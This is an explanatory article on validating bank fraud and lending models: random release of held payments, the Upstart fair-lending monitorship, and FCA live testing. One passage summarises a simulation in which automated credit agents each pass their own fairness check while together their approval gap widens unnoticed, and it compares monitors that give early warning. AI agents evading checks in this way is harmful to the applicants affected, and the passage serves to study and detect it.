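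A second approach is to estimate the missing outcomes from other data. *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses a stand-in for the outcomes of blocked payments. With the stand-in, its system caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than a conventional model did, which is most of the 15.0-point gain it achieved with the true outcomes. However, the paper cautions that the stand-in does not show whether any individual blocked payment was fraudulent.

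A bank can also learn about the payments it stops by comparing reviewers. If it assigns payments to reviewers at random, and a lenient one releases 95 out of 100 while a strict one releases 80, the lenient reviewer's outcomes give some idea of what would have happened to the 15 extra payments that the strict one stopped. The bank learns nothing about the five that both would have stopped. A lender can ask a credit bureau whether the people it refused repaid loans elsewhere, but only some of them will have found another lender, and often on different terms.

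### Releasing 100 payments at random

The invented bank learns what happens to the payments its reviewers release, but it often can't be sure that a payment they cancelled was fraudulent. It can find out how good the model's holds are by releasing a few held payments at random before anyone reviews them.

Suppose it releases 100 of the 10,000 payments that the model holds each day. After 30 days it has 3,000 payments, and after waiting a month or two for victims to come forward, it has nearly all of their outcomes. If a share p of them is fraudulent, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

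**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 3,000)**

The margin is largest when p is 50%, at 1.8 percentage points. If 300 of the 3,000 payments are fraudulent, the bank can estimate that 10% of all held payments are fraudulent, give or take 1.1 points. The bank can also test reviewers by having them judge copies of the same 3,000 payments, whose outcomes are known.

Smaller groups have wider margins. About 600 of the 3,000 payments would come from customers over 80, so for them the margin could be as much as 4 points. To halve any of these margins, the bank has to release four times as many payments.

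Insurers have a similar problem in reverse, because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) explains that investigating only the most suspicious claims can mislead an insurer about the signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, giving more suspicious claims a higher chance of selection. It adds that comparing such methods on real data is difficult, because that requires a sample of claims already chosen at random and investigated.

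### Is it right to release payments that look fraudulent?

If a tenth of the released payments are fraudulent and each fraud costs £3,000, the experiment would cost £30,000 a day, or £900,000 over 30 days. It would also leave about 300 victims, most of whom the reviewers would have protected.

The argument for running the experiment anyway is that holds cause harm too. If nine holds in ten are needless, the bank delays 270,000 honest payments in the same 30 days, and without the experiment it may not know. The argument against is that the bank knowingly exposes particular people to fraud without asking them. British banks must refund most victims of payment scams, up to £85,000, but a refund can come too late to pay the rent, and the criminals keep the money. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, and this harm is clearly foreseeable.

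The bank can reduce the harm by giving riskier payments a smaller chance of release. Suppose 8,000 of the held payments have lower risk scores and 2% of them are fraudulent, while 2,000 have higher scores and 42% of them are fraudulent. A simple random sample of 100 payments a day would include about 80 from the lower-scoring group and 20 from the higher-scoring group, releasing about ten frauds. If the bank samples 90 and 10 instead, it releases about six. An analyst then calculates the fraud rate for each group and combines the rates using the groups' true proportions, 80 to 20. Over 30 days, the change in sampling reduces the number of victims from 300 to 180 and increases the margin of error only from 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points.

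Some payments should stay out of the draw. If an employee suspects that the money comes from crime, releasing it could break money-laundering law. The bank may also want to exclude vulnerable customers, but then it will have no evidence about the people whose treatment its supervisor cares about most.

On balance, a small experiment of this kind is defensible for payments if the bank refunds every victim in full and decides beforehand which results would make it change the model. If no result would lead to a change, the experiment harms victims without any benefit. Random approval is harder to defend for loans, because a borrower who can't repay is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. A lender could keep such loans very small, but would then learn little about large ones.

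### What three years of testing found at Upstart

One of the most detailed public tests of a live lending model examined the machine-learning model that Upstart, a US company, uses to assess borrowers for partner banks. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of data on education could penalise people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges, which Upstart disputed. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and the firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

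The monitor looked for inputs that work as close substitutes for race, national origin, sex or age, and found no quantitative evidence of any. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that did not seem to be the main reason they helped predict repayment. The monitor tested each input separately, so the test could not rule out substitutes that the model creates by combining inputs.

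The monitor also measured results, as Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) explains. It divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. For example, if a lender approves 36% of Black applicants and 45% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.80. The monitor investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. It had to estimate applicants' race, and it chose not to adjust for creditworthiness because a legitimate test of creditworthiness may still have a fairer alternative.

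Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90 in all three periods the monitor studied (the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022). No other group tested fell below 0.90. Differences in interest rates stayed below the monitor's threshold for every group. In its second report, Relman Colfax stressed that such gaps do not by themselves show a breach of the law, and it has often found them in other lenders' models.

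The monitor then searched for a model with a smaller gap that still met Upstart's business needs. It found one that would probably have been suitable, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended a method for testing future versions instead of recommending a particular replacement.

### The disagreement that remained

Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and a test before every update. But according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the two sides could not agree on the important question of how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model.

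Suppose the current model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, with a likely range of 78 to 82, and the fairer one scores 79. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79 is within the current model's range. Upstart would compare both models on the same loans. If the fairer model is worse by a likely range of 0.7 to 1.3 points, the difference is real, and Upstart would not treat the two as equivalent. It argued that its business depends on lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy.

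Upstart's method is better for testing whether two models differ, because comparing them on the same loans removes much of the chance variation. But with enough loans, it would detect a drop in accuracy too small to matter. The monitor warned that lenders may rarely or never adopt a fairer model if it has to be exactly as accurate. The monitor's own method has the opposite weakness, because having less data widens the range and makes it easier for a worse model to pass.

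A third approach, which the monitor has seen at some lenders, avoids both problems. If a lender normally tolerates a 5% fall in a model's performance before rebuilding it, it can accept the same fall for fairer results. The lender sets that number for ordinary business reasons, so it can't easily claim later that a smaller fall is too large.

Upstart offered its own method of finding fairer models but, citing operating costs, planned to use it for approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80. According to a joint statement on Upstart's investor website, the monitor did not validate the company's claims for this method. No court has settled the dispute, and US regulators have since moved away from judging lenders by unequal results. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing that test from Regulation B.

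Outside lending, too, the monitor's ratio can miss large differences between groups. The fraud model releases 90% of payments from customers over 80 and 99.2% of everyone else's. The model passes with a ratio of 0.91, even though it holds the older customers' payments 12 times as often. When nearly everyone gets the good result, the bank should compare how often each group gets the bad one.

Even a twelvefold gap doesn't prove that the model is wrong. If 10% of held payments are fraudulent in both age groups, criminals may target older people more, and the model's holds may match that risk. Honest older customers still face far more delays than honest younger ones. The senior manager accountable for the model should decide whether that is acceptable, because it can't be settled by calculation.

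### When every agent passes its own check

A loan application often goes through several models or agents in turn. Suppose three agents check identity, fraud and affordability, and each approves 95% of the younger applicants who reach it and 99% of the older ones. The ratio at each step is 0.96, so every agent passes the 0.90 test. But 85.7% of younger applicants get through all three, compared with 97.0% of older ones, so the overall ratio is 0.88, which fails the test.

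A paper from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab examines a less obvious version. In September 2026, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 automated credit components that assess two groups of equally creditworthy people. One group has short credit records, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for this:

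**score = estimate − caution × uncertainty**

In the simulation, uncertainty is 0.30 for people with long records and 0.65 for people with short ones. With a caution of 0.3 and a cut-off of 0.45, an applicant with an estimate of 0.60 and a long record scores 0.51 (0.60 − 0.3 × 0.30) and gets the loan. An applicant with the same estimate and a short record scores 0.405 (0.60 − 0.3 × 0.65) and does not. Each component treats equal scores equally, so each passes its own fairness check.

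The components then grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about loan losses. Across 20 runs, the average gap in approval rates rose from 5 to 41 percentage points, but no checks failed. The gap stayed at 5.2 points when the simulation included a control that measured the overall gap and reduced some components' authority whenever it exceeded 5 points.

The numbers come from an invented world, and the control used perfect, immediate information about the gap, which no bank has. A single model with the same penalty would also favour people with long records, so the finding has less to do with agents than with checking procedures instead of outcomes. It still gives auditors a practical test, which is to compare the applications that enter the whole process with the approvals that leave it. One manager should be accountable for the overall outcome, because otherwise the owner of each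 agent can truthfully say that their own part works.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether a change in the overall mix of decisions can give early warning of a breach. A monitor that compared the mix with an expected pattern raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the first violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. They had designed the fault to begin among permitted actions, which favours the first monitor. A fault that leaves the mix unchanged would escape it.

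### Testing the whole system in live use

The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) explains that the programme also examines the whole system, including its setting, its input and output controls and the people involved, because a model's risks depend on how a firm uses it. Firms and the regulator's specialists first discuss the use, then agree on a framework for validating it, and finally test the system and evaluate the results together.

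The FCA (2025) announced a first group of seven firms, and a second group of eight joined in April 2026. Their tests finish at the end of the year, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the programme shows how a regulator thinks firms should test AI, but not whether such tests find faults the firms would have missed.

The FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025) lists "output-driven validation" among the ideas the programme set out to explore. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation argued that consistently good results might be enough assurance even if nobody can fully explain how a model works. This is reasonable for card payments, where a bank sees thousands of outcomes a week, but much less convincing for refused loans, which have no outcomes, and for disasters that happen once in ten years.

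Respondents also asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or a firm needs 95%, and whether a model should match human staff or beat them. A firm cannot answer these questions by testing the model. It has to choose its standards before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose whichever ones the model meets.

### An evidence file for the fraud model

The FCA expects firms of every size to monitor whether customers get good outcomes, but lets small firms use a short list of indicators if they can show how they find and address harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026). Even a large bank benefits from a summary that a director or examiner can read in ten minutes.

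Each claim in the file should be specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong. "The model is fair" is too vague to test, so the file should instead make claims such as "holds match fraud risk at every age". Internal audit should repeat part of the work from the original data. If every claim in the file passes, somebody has usually chosen easy ones. The file should also keep the claims that failed and name the manager who has to fix each one.

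All the entries below are invented. They cover September 2026, with outcomes known by November 30.

| Claim | Evidence | Who produced it | How internal audit re-performed it | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approved version made every decision | Hourly fingerprints matched on every server | IT operations | Recalculated the fingerprints for one random hour each day | Any file missing from the list |
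| At most 0.03% of released payments are fraudulent | 6,000 frauds among 29.7 million payments (0.02%) | Fraud analysts | Recounted from the payment ledger and victims' reports | Victims who report late or never |
| At least 8% of held payments are fraudulent | 300 of 3,000 payments released at random (10%, give or take 1.1 points) | Fraud analysts, with a random draw by validators | Repeated the draw and traced 60 outcomes | Payments excluded from the draw |
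| Errors cost less than £700,000 a day | £636,000 on average | Finance department | Recalculated from actual refunds and staff hours | Customers' own losses from late payments |
| Holds match fraud risk at every age | 10% of held payments were fraudulent, both for customers over 80 and for the rest | Validators | Recalculated from the original outcomes | Only 600 outcomes for customers over 80; honest ones still face 12 times as many holds |
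| No payment over £10,000 leaves without a separate check | **Failed:** seven payments had no check | Payment operations | Matched every large payment to the log of checks | Two payments of £6,000 to the same person |
| Reviewers decide at least 70% of cases correctly | **Not proven:** 150 of 200 planted cases (75%, but plausibly 69% to 81%) | Risk department | Judged 50 of the cases without seeing the answers | Old cases may be easier than new ones |
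| The model stays within its limits on unusual days | **Failed:** passed 11 of 12 tests, but not the one with customer histories missing | Validators | Reran three tests, including the failed one | Emergencies that nobody has tested |
| Staff can stop a fault within 40 minutes | 34 minutes in a drill | Payment operations | Timed the last payment at the receiving end | Only one drill; faults that set off no alarm |
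| The bank finds most faults before customers do | Alarms or staff found 9 of the past year's 11 incidents | Risk department | Compared the incident list with complaints and system logs | Faults that nobody has found |
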